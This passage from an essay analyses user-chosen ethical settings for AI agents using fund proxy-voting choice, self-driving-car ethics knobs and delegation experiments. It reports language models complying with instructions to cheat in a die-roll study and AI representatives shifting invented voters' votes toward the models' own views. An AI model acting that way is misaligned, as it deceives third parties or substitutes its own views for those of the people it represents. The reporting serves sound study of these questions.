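Emissions do not offset each other in this way. The two furniture sellers described earlier offered goods that caused 500 and 300 kilograms of emissions, and the cleaner goods cost $80 more. If 60 agents buy from the cleaner seller and 40 from the cheaper one, total emissions are 38 tonnes, compared with 50 if everyone had bought the cheaper goods and 30 if everyone had bought the cleaner ones. The 60 cleaner orders save 12 tonnes whatever the other 40 agents buy, but they can't prevent the 20 tonnes caused by the cheaper orders. A majority of shareholders can carry a proposal for the whole company,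 while a majority of these buyers changes only its own orders, and only that majority pays the extra $80 per order.

The same purchase can have some effects that offset those of other users' purchases and others that accumulate. If some users' agents avoid a seller for political reasons and others favour it for the opposite reasons, its sales may hardly change, but the emissions from every order still add up.

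Dividing agents among settings also gives up bargaining power. A provider that told every agent to buy only from sellers who disclose their emissions might persuade most sellers to disclose them. If only a few users chose that rule, sellers could accept losing those orders and still not disclose. This is the fragmentation objection again, and the reply is again that users did not ask the provider to bargain for them. That reply is fairly strong for an AI provider because, like an index manager, it has customers with all kinds of views, most of whom did not choose it for its stance on public questions. Users who want to bargain together could adopt a setting written by a consumer group, but they would need to know how many others had adopted it.

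### Publishing the totals

Votes at a company meeting are counted, so shareholders learn what they decided and how large the minority was. There would be no such count of agents' purchases, letters and bookings. Sixty percent of users might favour a stance without any of them knowing they were the majority. Users also could not tell whether their agents had offset one another or added to a harm that most users wanted to reduce. The provider might be the only party able to find out.

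The provider could partly remedy this by publishing totals, as Vanguard does. Vanguard's 2025 report gives the share of assets under each policy and shows how each policy voted. In the Russell 1000 Index Fund, for example, the ESG policy supported 63 percent of shareholder proposals, the wealth-focused policy 37 percent, Vanguard's own policy 8 percent and the board-aligned policy 1 percent. An AI provider could publish how many people had each setting, how much money agents spent under it and what else they did. Officials who receive agents' letters about a proposed rule would find totals for each side especially useful.

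The provider would have to state what it was counting. Vanguard's 2025 summary says that no more than 35 percent of participating shareholders selected any one policy, but the notes to its table define the figures as shares of assets. In the example of the 1,000 investors, confusing the share of investors with the share of assets would turn 26 percent support into 56 percent, or the reverse.

Publishing totals puts users' privacy at risk, because a social setting can reveal a person's political views. Suppose a provider reports settings for each workplace, and the number of "climate-conscious" users in a team of twelve rises from three to four in the week one new person joins. If nobody else has changed their setting, colleagues can work out what the newcomer chose. Breakdowns by age, sex or wealth carry a similar risk in small groups, and the provider would first have to collect those details.

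Rounding would reduce the risk. Among 100,000 users, rounding each total to the nearest hundred would usually hide a single person's choice and change the total by at most 0.05 percentage points. The provider could also add a small random error, since one person's choice can still move a rounded total from one hundred to the next. But rounding would show a setting with 40 users as having none, so the people with the most unusual views would be the least likely to learn that anyone shared them.

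## Choosing one policy for thousands of decisions

An investor who picks a voting policy approves a general rule before seeing the ballot items it will apply to. In the 2025 proxy season, the policies on Vanguard's menu covered nearly 14,000 ballot items at 1,300 company meetings, and each investor who took part chose one policy for all of them.

Some votes would probably have surprised the people who chose the policies. Reappointing an auditor is normally uncontroversial, yet in Vanguard's Mega Cap Index Fund the Glass Lewis ESG policy supported only 24 percent of auditors, while Vanguard's own policy and the Egan-Jones wealth-focused policy each supported 99 percent. The wealth-focused policy opposed about a third of executive pay packages at the fund's companies, more than the ESG policy, which opposed 22 percent. There may be good reasons for these votes, but someone who picked the ESG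 policy because of climate change probably wasn't thinking about auditors.

Most ballot items concern directors and executive pay. The Ash Center reports that people surveyed by Montagnes and colleagues were less certain of their views on governance than on environmental and social questions. So investors may know least about the questions their policy covers most often.

### A model of keeping or delegating a vote

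Managers employ people to study individual cases, so an investor who takes back a vote may lose some of the manager's knowledge in exchange for a closer match with their own values. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) models this trade-off mathematically.

In the model, a fund owns a whole company on behalf of an odd number of investors with one share each. A proposal is equally likely to be good or bad for the company, and it passes if a majority of the shares support it. Every investor gains 1 if a good proposal passes, loses 1 if a bad one passes, and gets 0 if the proposal is rejected. If it passes, each investor also gains or loses a private amount, *x*, which might reflect how they feel about an environmental policy. These private amounts average zero.

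The manager receives a signal about whether the proposal is good, and the signal is right with probability *p*. Investors may have signals of their own. The manager wants to maximize investors' total payoff but doesn't know any individual's *x*. Each investor knows their own *x* and decides whether to delegate before the signals arrive. Malenko and Malenko compare this arrangement with one in which the manager casts every vote and one in which every investor has to vote.

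If all the investors want the same thing, letting each choose whether to vote or delegate improves decisions. Suppose three investors are each right 70 percent of the time, a manager is right 75 percent of the time, and all four make mistakes independently. If the manager casts all three votes, the decision is right 75 percent of the time. If the investors all vote for themselves, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. If one delegates and two vote, it is right 80.5 percent of the time, because the decision then draws on three separate opinions, including the manager's more accurate one. None of the three could improve the result by switching, and because they share a goal, each investor's best choice is also best for the group.

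Investors who know nothing would delegate. If the law made them vote, the decision would be no better than a coin toss. Malenko and Malenko therefore favour voluntary programmes over a compulsory scheme like the INDEX Act.

### When investors disagree

Now suppose the investors have no information and their private amounts differ. An investor's decision matters only when the other votes are tied. An investor with a positive *x* who keeps the vote will support the proposal and receive *x* on average, since the good and bad effects on the company cancel out. The manager would support the proposal half the time, and the effect on the company would then average *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Delegating is therefore worth ½(2*p* − 1 + *x*), which is at least as much as *x* whenever *x* is no greater than 2*p* − 1. The same reasoning applies in reverse to opponents.

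When *p* is 0.75, the dividing line is 0.5. An investor whose *x* is 0.4 gets 0.45 by delegating and 0.4 by voting, so they delegate. One whose *x* is 0.8 gets 0.65 by delegating and 0.8 by voting, so they vote. Voting is the better choice for the second investor, but whenever their vote overturns the manager's, every other investor loses information worth 0.5. Malenko and Malenko call this the information effect, and because of it, too few people may delegate.

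A second effect can lead too many investors to delegate. The vote can be close only if most investors with strong views oppose the manager's position. Delegating then helps the manager defeat those investors.

Malenko and Malenko give a numerical example with five investors and *p* at 0.75. The expected share of investors with moderate views, meaning an *x* between −0.5 and 0.5, is 60 percent in the first case and 30 percent in the second. The table shows the average payoff per investor, with its parts calculated from their formula.

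| | More moderates | Fewer moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Voting choice: gain from the manager's information | 0.221 | 0.132 |
| Voting choice: gain from reflecting preferences | 0.031 | 0.109 |
| Voting choice: total | 0.252 | 0.241 |
| Manager casts every vote | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Every investor has to vote | 0.103 | 0.145 |

In the second case, investors would do better to leave every vote with the manager, even though they disagree more and disagreement would seem to favor choice. The differences are small and depend on invented numbers. The result reverses if people with strong views come to hold them more strongly while moderates stay moderate. Choice then beats leaving every vote with the manager, and in extreme cases compulsory voting beats both.

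### Why the manager may learn less

So far the manager's information has been free. When it costs money, letting investors take back their votes can leave them worse off even if they all want the same thing. Consider a manager who keeps 1 percent of any value it adds and could spend $60,000 studying a proposal. If it controls all the votes, the study adds $10 million for investors and $100,000 for the manager, so the manager pays for it. If enough investors take back their votes that the study is half as likely to affect the decision, the manager's expected gain falls to $50,000 and it doesn't do the study. The remaining investors then have no reason to delegate to it.

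In the model, this can happen purely because each investor expects nobody else to delegate. Then nobody does, and the manager learns nothing. The harm depends on how easily investors can learn for themselves. Several well-informed pension funds might together decide better than one manager, but ordinary savers probably would not. Other shareholders can also make up some of the loss. When a large block breaks up, a hedge fund's vote is more likely to be decisive, so the fund has more reason to do research.

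These results assume that nobody abstains, that the manager casts all its votes the same way and, in the basic version, that it has no agenda of its own. In an extension where the manager does have an agenda, the clients who still delegate are mostly those who share its bias, which supports Gomtsian and Gosling's warning about the manager's own interests. Malenko and Malenko also cite a supportive test by Fan, Shu and Xie, who used delegation records from an online organisation governed by its members' votes.

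In the model, every investor makes a deliberate decision, but nearly all of Vanguard's investors have made none. Vanguard therefore still has most of its reason to study proposals, and the warning applies better to BlackRock, where uptake is much higher when measured by assets. Investors who choose a proxy adviser's policy also get the adviser's research, so their votes may be better informed than those of the uninformed investors in the model.

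The manager's knowledge is also useful only if its vote depends on the case. According to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard releases investment stewardship report* (2026), Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social shareholder proposals it evaluated at American companies. It may have studied each one and rejected it on its merits. But if its policy would have led it to reject nearly all of them anyway, investors who took back those votes lost very little information.

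### What carries over to an agent

Letting a user choose a social setting risks stopping the AI agent from acting on information it has. If a user tells an agent always to buy goods with a particular environmental label, and the agent finds good evidence that the label is worthless, it has to ignore either the evidence or the instruction. The setting doesn't reduce the information available to any user's agent, because the provider can run the same model for everyone.

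A setting that fixes how much something matters avoids this better than one that fixes the answer. An agent told to pay up to $100 to avoid a tonne of emissions can still use everything it knows about the goods. The same is true in Malenko and Malenko's model. If an investor whose *x* is 0.4 gave that figure to an agent that had the manager's signal, the agent would oppose the proposal on bad news and get 0.45 on average, compared with 0.4 for an agent told always to vote in favour. For an investor whose *x* is 0.8, the two instructions produce the same votes, because the investor would favour the proposal even after bad news.

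The provider might also put less effort into getting contested questions right. The customers most likely to complain about a careless default would have already chosen another setting, and the provider could tell critics that users are free to do the same. This worry is weaker here than for funds, because most users would probably stay on the default, and better knowledge of, say, suppliers' emissions would improve the agent's work under several settings at once. But a provider may want to offer settings even if they don't improve decisions. In another extension of the model, a manager offers choice to stop clients from leaving, even though investors as a whole would be better off without it.

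### When the setting and the case conflict

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) describes an investor who generally supports climate proposals but makes exceptions for the industry they work in. A short menu of voting policies doesn't allow for that exception. A user could write it into an agent's setting, but only if they thought of it in advance.

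A user with a "climate-conscious" setting might ask an agent to arrange a trip to see a parent in hospital 600 kilometres away. The train takes seven hours and the flight takes one. The setting is only evidence of what the user wants, and the fact that their parent is in hospital is better evidence. Hardly anyone who chose the setting would want it to decide this journey, so the agent should offer the flight.

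A different user has told an agent to avoid clothing firms that treat their workers badly, and then sees a half-price coat from one of them. If the user tells the agent to buy the coat, it should, since the user could change the setting anyway, though it might mention the conflict once first. But if the user has said nothing, the agent shouldn't assume that a large enough discount would change their mind, because people often make rules for themselves when they expect to be tempted.

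A clear instruction about a case the user has considered should therefore outrank the setting. Otherwise the agent should follow the setting, unless doing so would plainly defeat its purpose or sacrifice something that obviously matters more to the user. Deciding what is plain or obvious still leaves the agent some discretion, which the provider's own views could influence, and that is a reason to keep the exceptions narrow. A rule made in advance is also harder to manipulate than a judgement about a particular purchase, which an agent or a seller can influence by choosing which facts to mention first.

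People's choices in particular cases may reveal more about their preferences than their general statements do. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent that followed people's written instructions with one that learned from their choices. For about three-quarters of participants, the agent that learned from choices did at least as well. But participants often couldn't tell which agent suited them. Leaving out ties, 56 percent delegated to the more accurate one, which was not significantly better than guessing. A user may trust a carefully written setting that describes them poorly.

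### Asking about each case

An agent could avoid guessing by asking the user every time. Spending one minute on each of Vanguard's 14,000 ballot items would take about 233 hours, or nearly six working weeks. An agent that makes purchases would have fewer questions, but a user who approves dozens of requests a day will probably stop reading them. The agent would then be making decisions that appear to be the user's.

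Choosing by issue would be less work than choosing by item, and it would let investors keep only the votes they care about. Malenko and Malenko warn that this could reduce the use of the manager's information. At present, an investor who has strong views only on animal welfare may leave all their votes with the manager because the alternative is to take back all of them. But another investor may have taken back every vote because of that issue, and with choice by issue they could return the rest.

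An agent could also ask the user only when it is unsure. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested this with a digital twin, a model set up to answer as a particular person would. The twin answered survey questions itself when its confidence was above 75 percent and passed the rest, 48.9 percent, to the person. At that rate, an investor would still have to decide more than 6,800 of Vanguard's ballot items. On a seven-point scale, the twin's predictions were off by an average of 0.97 points when it was confident and 1.22 points overall, which implies about 1.5 points when it was not confident. Its confident answers were more accurate, but an error of nearly one point is enough to turn mild support into indifference.

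### Predicting the user's answer

Fulay and colleagues would have an AI system predict the vote instead. Each fund investor would answer questions about their views, and a language model would use the answers to estimate how likely they would be to support each proposal. The fund would add up these estimates, weighted by how much each person had invested. It could then split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. Investors would see how the system had voted for them and why, and could correct it.

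Small design decisions could change the result. Say three investors own 50, 30 and 20 percent of a fund, and the model estimates their chances of supporting a proposal at 90, 40 and 20 percent. Weighted by ownership, support is 61 percent. If the fund first rounds each estimate to a yes or a no, support falls to 50 percent.

The proposal could record exceptions that no menu could include, and it would give a voice to people who now have almost none. But Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that it might be less accurate for some groups than for others, that investors might stop paying attention, and that it is unclear who would be accountable for a wrong vote. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) explores similar representatives that citizens could use to judge many policy proposals without studying each one.

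An early experiment supports the idea that predicting people's views on each policy can improve on having them choose a bundle of policies. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used language models to predict people's views on individual proposals from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The predictions were more accurate than assuming that everyone supported everything their preferred candidate proposed.

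*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) tested predictions of individuals' answers to 150 core questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Language model given demographic details | 60.4% |
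| Language model given an interview | 69.4% |
| Language model given an interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

Predictions based on demographic details were barely more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer. Adding an interview and survey answers cut errors by about a third compared with that baseline. A conventional statistical method did almost as well, at 72.6 percent, but it was trained on other people's answers to the same questions. A fund would often lack such answers for a new proposal.

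People also change their own answers, so no prediction could be perfect. To allow for this, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes dividing a model's accuracy by the person's consistency when asked again two weeks later. A score of 1 means that the model predicts people's answers as well as their own earlier answers do. The paper cites General Social Survey scores of 0.86 for models given interviews and surveys and 0.74 for models given only demographic details. The score for economic games, in which people make decisions about money, was only 0.66. This is discouraging for an agent that spends money, because its work is closer to the games than to the survey.

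Other results are worse. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large preregistered study, found that twins captured individuals only slightly better than personas with no personal information. It covered a wide range of tasks, which may partly explain the weaker result. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that predictions of personality often stayed close to the population average, so a low average error did not show that a model had captured any particular person.

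This kind of error is easy to miss. If 70 of 100 users support something and a model predicts that they all do, it is right 70 percent of the time and wrong about all 30 who don't. If it instead gives each user a 70 percent chance of support, a fund that adds up the estimates gets the correct total, even though the estimates don't distinguish one user from another. An agent acting for one user can't rely on errors cancelling out this way.

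Fulay, Demir and colleagues suggest that AI representatives might eventually vote as investors would if they had time to study each proposal. This could restore the knowledge that people lose when they vote for themselves, but the prediction would be hard to check because the better-informed investor doesn't exist.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested something similar with four language models and 100 invented American voters. In one condition, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. In the other, it estimated how good a yes or a no would be for that voter in the short and long term, then voted for the better option. When the models gave the long term most weight, their votes moved towards expert opinion on subjects such as vaccination and carbon emissions. On contested policies, each model's votes moved towards the answer that model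 gave when asked for its own view, and average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent.

The change was much larger for Republican profiles than for Democratic ones. On contested policies, votes cast for Republican profiles agreed with the model's own view 19 percent of the time when the model predicted their votes and nearly 62 percent when it judged their interests. For Democratic profiles, agreement fell from 92 to 86 percent. Because the voters were invented, the experiment can't show which votes real people would have endorsed. The models are also now old. Their own views matched expert opinion on every subject where experts agreed, so the results can't show whether their votes followed the evidence or their own views.

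## When one user's choice affects other people

An agent that follows its user's wishes perfectly can still leave other people worse off. Some settings, such as reply length or the currency used for prices, affect only the user, but others burden people who had no part in the choice. If a user tells an agent to get a good restaurant table whatever it takes, it might book five and cancel four at the last minute. The user gets a choice of times, but the restaurants lose business and other diners can't find a table. If enough agents do this, their own users won't find one either.

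### A choice that leaves everyone worse off

Suppose 100 people use agents, and each can pick a restrained setting or an unrestrained one. A restrained agent never holds spare bookings. Its user loses convenience worth $3 a month, but each of the 100 users, including its own, gains a benefit worth $0.10 a month. If only one person picks the restrained setting, that person is $2.90 a month worse off, while the other 99 users together gain $9.90.

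If *m* other users pick the restrained setting, a user gets 0.1*m* from the unrestrained setting and 0.1(*m* + 1) − 3 from the restrained one, which is 2.9 less whatever the others do. If all users consider only their own payoff, they will therefore all pick the unrestrained setting and get 0. If all 100 had picked the restrained one, each would have given up 3 and received 10, a gain of 7. Economists call this a social dilemma.

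| Users who restrain their agents | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each other user | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.9 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | 210 |
| 60 | 3 | 6 | 420 |
| 100 | 7 | – | 700 |

All 100 users could sensibly pick the unrestrained setting and also vote for a rule against it, because each user's setting governs only their own agent, while the rule would govern all 100. Fund investors don't face this problem in the same form, because all shareholders share the cost of a proposal that passes.

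The result changes if users care about one another. Someone who valued other users' gains 30 percent as much as their own would count the 9.9 as 2.97. That is slightly more than the 2.9 they lose, so they would pick the restrained setting.

The analysis also changes if users disagree about whether the effect is a benefit. Suppose 60 of them get 0.1 from each restrained agent and the other 40 get nothing. If everyone is restrained, the 60 each gain 7 and the 40 each lose 3. The total is still positive, but the 40 would vote against a rule requiring restraint, and they don't object to the result of free choice. Many contested public questions resemble this case more than the restaurant bookings.

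### The ethics setting in a self-driving car

The closest earlier debate is about self-driving cars. A car that can't stop in time might have to hit pedestrians or swerve in a way that kills its passenger. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed letting the passenger decide in advance with a three-setting control. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passenger to save other people, and in egoistic mode it does the reverse. In impartial mode it gives every life the same weight, so it normally minimises deaths.

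Their argument is mainly legal. The law may excuse a driver who kills someone else to save their own life, under a defence called the state of necessity. The danger must be serious, the driver must not have caused it, there must be no other way to avoid it, and the response must be proportionate. A programmer who writes the car's rules faces no such danger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would accept a programmer's decision to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. If the passenger makes the decision, the defence may apply again, because the passenger's own life is in danger. They also expect people to accept the cars more readily if passengers can choose.

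The defence fits the passenger less well than it fits a driver, because a driver reacts in an instant to immediate danger, while a passenger sets the knob calmly, perhaps months before any crash.

Real crashes are rarely certain to kill, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. The passenger gives their own life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and another person's life gets 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each person's weight by their probability of death and takes the course with the lower result. Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, and driving on has a 90 percent chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.30 and driving on scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 percent, driving on would score 0.28 and the car would drive on, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

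At 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10 percent risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should allow this. They say each legal system would have to decide how much selfishness to accept, and they would hold the manufacturer liable for a knob that permitted more. So even this proposal for user choice includes a limit for everyone, and its effect depends greatly on where it is set. If the law capped *x* at 0.6, the car would have to swerve whenever the passenger's risk was less than two-thirds of the pedestrian's, compared with less than one-nineteenth if the cap were 0.95.

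Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that the government should require every car to use the same ethics setting, one that minimises harm. Bracanović summarises their reasoning in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. A selfish setting protects whoever uses it. Some people would start with a setting that sacrifices them to save a larger number, but they would switch to the selfish one when they eventually noticed that its users were taking advantage of them. More people would then die in traffic, and everyone's own risk would rise. Manufacturers probably couldn't solve the problem themselves because, as Contissa and colleagues point out, passengers buy or rent the cars, so the market would reward makers for protecting them.

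This argument has the same form as the example of the 100 users, and it depends on people being passengers at some times and pedestrians at others. Suppose every unavoidable crash involves one passenger and three pedestrians. If cars protect their passengers, three people die each time, and if cars minimise deaths, one does. Someone equally likely to be any of the four would cut their risk of dying in such a crash from 75 to 25 percent by agreeing to the mandatory setting. But a person who drives everywhere and hardly ever walks would be safer if all cars protected their passengers. A person who walks everywhere and never rides in a car would gain from the agreement but has no car setting to choose.

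Surveys support the premise that people would choose selfishly. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of American residents. In the first, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, 259 people rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy different cars. When they imagined riding with a family member, the median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave a program that killed its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in their own.

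The surveys also suggested that a mandatory setting could put buyers off. Among the 393 people in the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a regulation requiring cars to minimise deaths and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be both necessary and counterproductive, since it could delay cars that are safer in every other way. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, self-driving cars that protected their passengers would kill 100, and cars that minimised deaths would kill 95. If a rule to minimise deaths delayed the switch by one year, 900 more people would die, and the rule would take 180 years to save as many, at five a year.

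These answers came from people paid 25 cents to imagine a product they couldn't yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that attitudes may change. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths, and that most cars carry only one person. But a family buys one car for all its journeys, and if that car had a knob, the family could switch to the egoistic setting whenever a child was on board.

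People may be less selfish when they program a car than when they buy one. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which most participants programmed their own car to save five pedestrians instead of the driver, although the perceived risk of injury affected their choices. Programming a car in an experiment probably feels more like answering a moral question than buying one does.

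Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting. A personal setting, he argues, uses pedestrians merely as a means to the passenger's survival, and they never agreed to it. A mandatory one lets the state treat people the same way, and also takes a moral decision away from the individual. He would give cars no rule for choosing between lives. A German government ethics commission similarly said that human lives must not be "offset" against each other. However, a car without such a rule still does something when it can't stop in time, perhaps braking hard in its lane. If all cars did this, it would also be a common setting that no passenger could change.

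### What people tell a machine to do

Experiments with real money give a better idea of whether people would choose restraint. Some found that people cooperate more when a machine acts for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports that de Melo and colleagues found this in a 2019 experiment with a social dilemma. Programming a machine in advance seems to make people think about the long-term consequences of their choices.

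Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested a different game. Six people each started with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 120 units, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90 percent chance of losing everything. Some people played for themselves, some picked one of five ready-made agents, and some customised an agent by specifying how much it should contribute in response to the others' contributions.

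When people played for themselves, 66.7 percent of groups reached the target. The rate was 87 percent with ready-made agents and 87.5 percent with customised ones. These figures come from very few groups (12, 15 and 8), and one more failure among the customised groups would have lowered their rate to 75 percent. In groups that mixed three people with three agents, the rate was 68.8 percent, barely higher than for people alone. Most participants who had used an agent said they would rather play for themselves next time, though customising the agent made them more willing to use one again.

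A larger experiment, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), did not find the same improvement. It had 460 people in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50 percent risk of loss. People who used agents contributed more often, but their groups did not succeed more often. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, about half of the groups with agents reached the target, compared with 91 percent of the groups without. People playing for themselves could adjust during the game, while those with agents had to wait until it was over, and their groups often gave too much or too little.

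The agents did have one advantage, which appeared when everyone played an unexpected second game. People whose agents had failed in the first game greatly increased their contributions, while groups that had failed without agents tended to contribute less than those that had succeeded.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found a much less encouraging effect in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants privately rolled a die ten times and earned 1 to 6 cents a roll, depending on the number they reported. In the first study, 597 people either reported their own rolls or had a machine do it. Some gave the machine a rule stating what to report for each number, some chose a set of example reports for it to learn from, and some moved a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, people could choose to report for themselves,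 and the results among those who used the machine were very similar.

| Experiment | How people instructed the machine | Result without a machine | Result with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | Picked a ready-made agent | 66.7% of groups succeeded | 87% |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | Customised an agent | 66.7% of groups succeeded | 87.5% |
| Terrucha and colleagues, five possible contributions | Customised an agent | 91% of groups succeeded | About 50% |
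| Köbis and colleagues | Wrote an explicit rule | 95% of people were honest | About 75% |
| Köbis and colleagues | Chose example reports | 95% of people were honest | About 50% |
| Köbis and colleagues | Set a goal on a dial | 95% of people were honest | About 15% |

The 15 percent figure makes the dial look somewhat worse than it was. Köbis and colleagues counted only the most accurate of its seven positions as honest, so people choosing at random would have scored 14 percent. But the main findings held when the researchers measured how far the reported numbers exceeded the rolls, so the scoring alone doesn't explain the effect.

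The experiments probably produced different results for several reasons. In the group game, contributing also protected the player's own money. With a 90 percent risk, a player whose whole group contributed its fair share kept 20 units, while a player in a group that gave nothing could expect only 4. With a 50 percent risk, both averaged 20, so people had less to gain by cooperating. In the die-roll task, cheating paid more and cost no other player anything.

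An agent can also stop people from reacting in anger. Someone who sees others contribute nothing may stop contributing too, but an agent keeps to its instructions. Fernández Domingos and colleagues call this a commitment device. This can't help in the die-roll task, where people have nobody to react to.

How people gave their instructions probably matters most for the design of settings. Players in the group games chose amounts, or at least chose an agent that followed a fixed pattern. The dial let people profit from false reports without telling the machine to lie. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter of the instructions asked for dishonesty, about the same as with explicit rules. But people who wrote explicit rules still cheated more often than people who reported for themselves, so vagueness isn't the whole explanation.

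A slider from "save me money" to "be considerate" would therefore be a poor social setting. So would the continuous knob in a car, unless it showed the passenger what a setting of 0.95 would mean for a pedestrian. By contrast, the rule suggested earlier for purchases, "pays up to $100 to avoid a tonne of emissions", lets the user see what the agent will do.

Köbis and colleagues also gave the written instructions to human agents and to language models. When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the humans refused, although they were paid to comply. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

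In 2026, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reported that people cooperated with language-model agents that acted fairly as they would with humans, but not with agents that acted selfishly or altruistically. This counts against settings that tell an agent to always give way, since the user would lose out without gaining much cooperation in return.

### Restraint on condition that others join

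A user might be willing to restrain their agent if enough other people did the same. Suppose each of the 100 users can agree to the restrained setting on condition that at least 60 agree in total. If exactly 60 do, each of them gets 3. If one withdraws, the agreement fails and everyone gets 0, so none of the 60 has a reason to leave. Under this condition, users don't need to fear being exploited, and Gogoll and Müller's argument depends on that fear.

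The conditional setting still leaves users tempted to let others contribute. The 40 users who stay out get 6 each, and a 61st member would give up 3 for an extra benefit of 0.1. A threshold of 100 would solve this, since any user who refused would lose a gain of 7, but then one person who never opened the settings could block the agreement. If only 2.3 percent of users made a choice, as at Vanguard, the agreement would fall far short of even 60 members. A provider could probably reach 60 easily by making the conditional setting the default, but few of the people bound by it would have decided to join.

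The wording of the condition also matters, because if every agent waits until it sees 60 others being restrained, none will start. Agents would have to count promises instead of actions, and begin together once there were enough. The customised agents in the 2022 experiment avoided the problem differently, with a separate instruction for the first round.

Different users would also want different thresholds, which could make the agreement fragile. Suppose 35 users require at least 35 members, another 25 require at least 60, and 20 more require at least 80. All 80 can be members at once. But if one of the first 35 leaves, the total drops to 79 and the 20 who require 80 withdraw. That leaves 59, so the next 25 withdraw, and then the remaining 34 do. Committing everyone for a fixed period, such as three months, would prevent a single departure from ending the agreement immediately.

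People seem to like conditional instructions. Of the 284 people who programmed agents in Terrucha and colleagues' experiment, only 16 gave them a completely fixed pattern of contributions. But people may not choose the condition "restrain if enough others do". Among the 48 people who customised agents in the 2022 experiment, 41 percent chose agents that contributed more when others gave too little, and about 10 percent chose agents that gave more when others did. Making up a shortfall is sensible when a group has a fixed target. Restaurant bookings have no target, and an agent that was restrained only when others weren't would help the people who took advantage of it.

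Conditional settings also need an honest count of members. Agents from rival providers would have to rely on one another's counts. A provider whose agents broke their promises could also let its users benefit from everyone else's restraint without showing any themselves.

### Settings that need a common floor

The simpler remedy is a minimum standard that every agent meets whatever its user has chosen. Users could still choose to do more. A minimum standard is easiest to justify when all users would be better off under it, including those who would otherwise pick the selfish setting. Rules against holding spare bookings, or against sending the same complaint a hundred times to move up a queue, are good examples.

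A floor can require only partial restraint. In the example of the 100 users, suppose each user gives up 1 for the first half of the benefit and 2 more for the second half. A floor that required only the first half would give each user a benefit of 5 in return for giving up 1. The net gain would be 4 of the possible 7, for a third of the sacrifice. Under such a floor, an agent could hold two tables for an hour, but never five until the last minute.

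A provider would find it hard to impose a floor alone. If a provider with 50 of the 100 users made all its agents fully restrained, each of its users would get 2 instead of 0. Everyone else would get 5, and a customer who moved to a rival would get 4.9, so each customer would have a reason to leave. This resembles the reluctance that Bonnefon and colleagues found among car buyers, except that switching agents is much easier than continuing to drive oneself. The floor would therefore have to cover competing providers too.

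Another possibility is to charge for the selfish setting, much as Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for an egoistic car. In the original example, a charge of 9.9 would equal the total loss an unrestrained user causes the other 99. Nearly everyone would pick the restrained setting, but a user who would lose 20 from restraint could pay the charge instead. This works well for restaurant tables but is much less acceptable for the risk of killing a pedestrian, since rich passengers could buy the right to endanger other people.

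The case for a floor is even stronger when the burden falls on outsiders. If 100 agents save their users money by lying to small shopkeepers, the users might all be happy, and no agreement among them would protect the shopkeepers. Users should therefore not be able to turn off an agent's honesty towards the people it deals with. A general instruction to behave ethically may not be enough to ensure that honesty. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, the most effective safeguard was a strongly worded prohibition specific to the task, and even the safeguards that reduced cheating usually didn't eliminate it.

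A floor is hardest to justify when people disagree about the goal. Everyone who books restaurants can see the point of a rule against holding five tables, but users who care little about emissions would be worse off under a rule that made every agent pay $100 to avoid a tonne. Emissions still harm other people, so leaving the choice entirely to users isn't neutral. A lower floor, perhaps $10 a tonne, would leave most of the decision to users while ruling out purchases that do great harm to save a few cents. Some users would object even to that, and a provider would need some authority to overrule them.

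## Whose consent makes a stance legitimate

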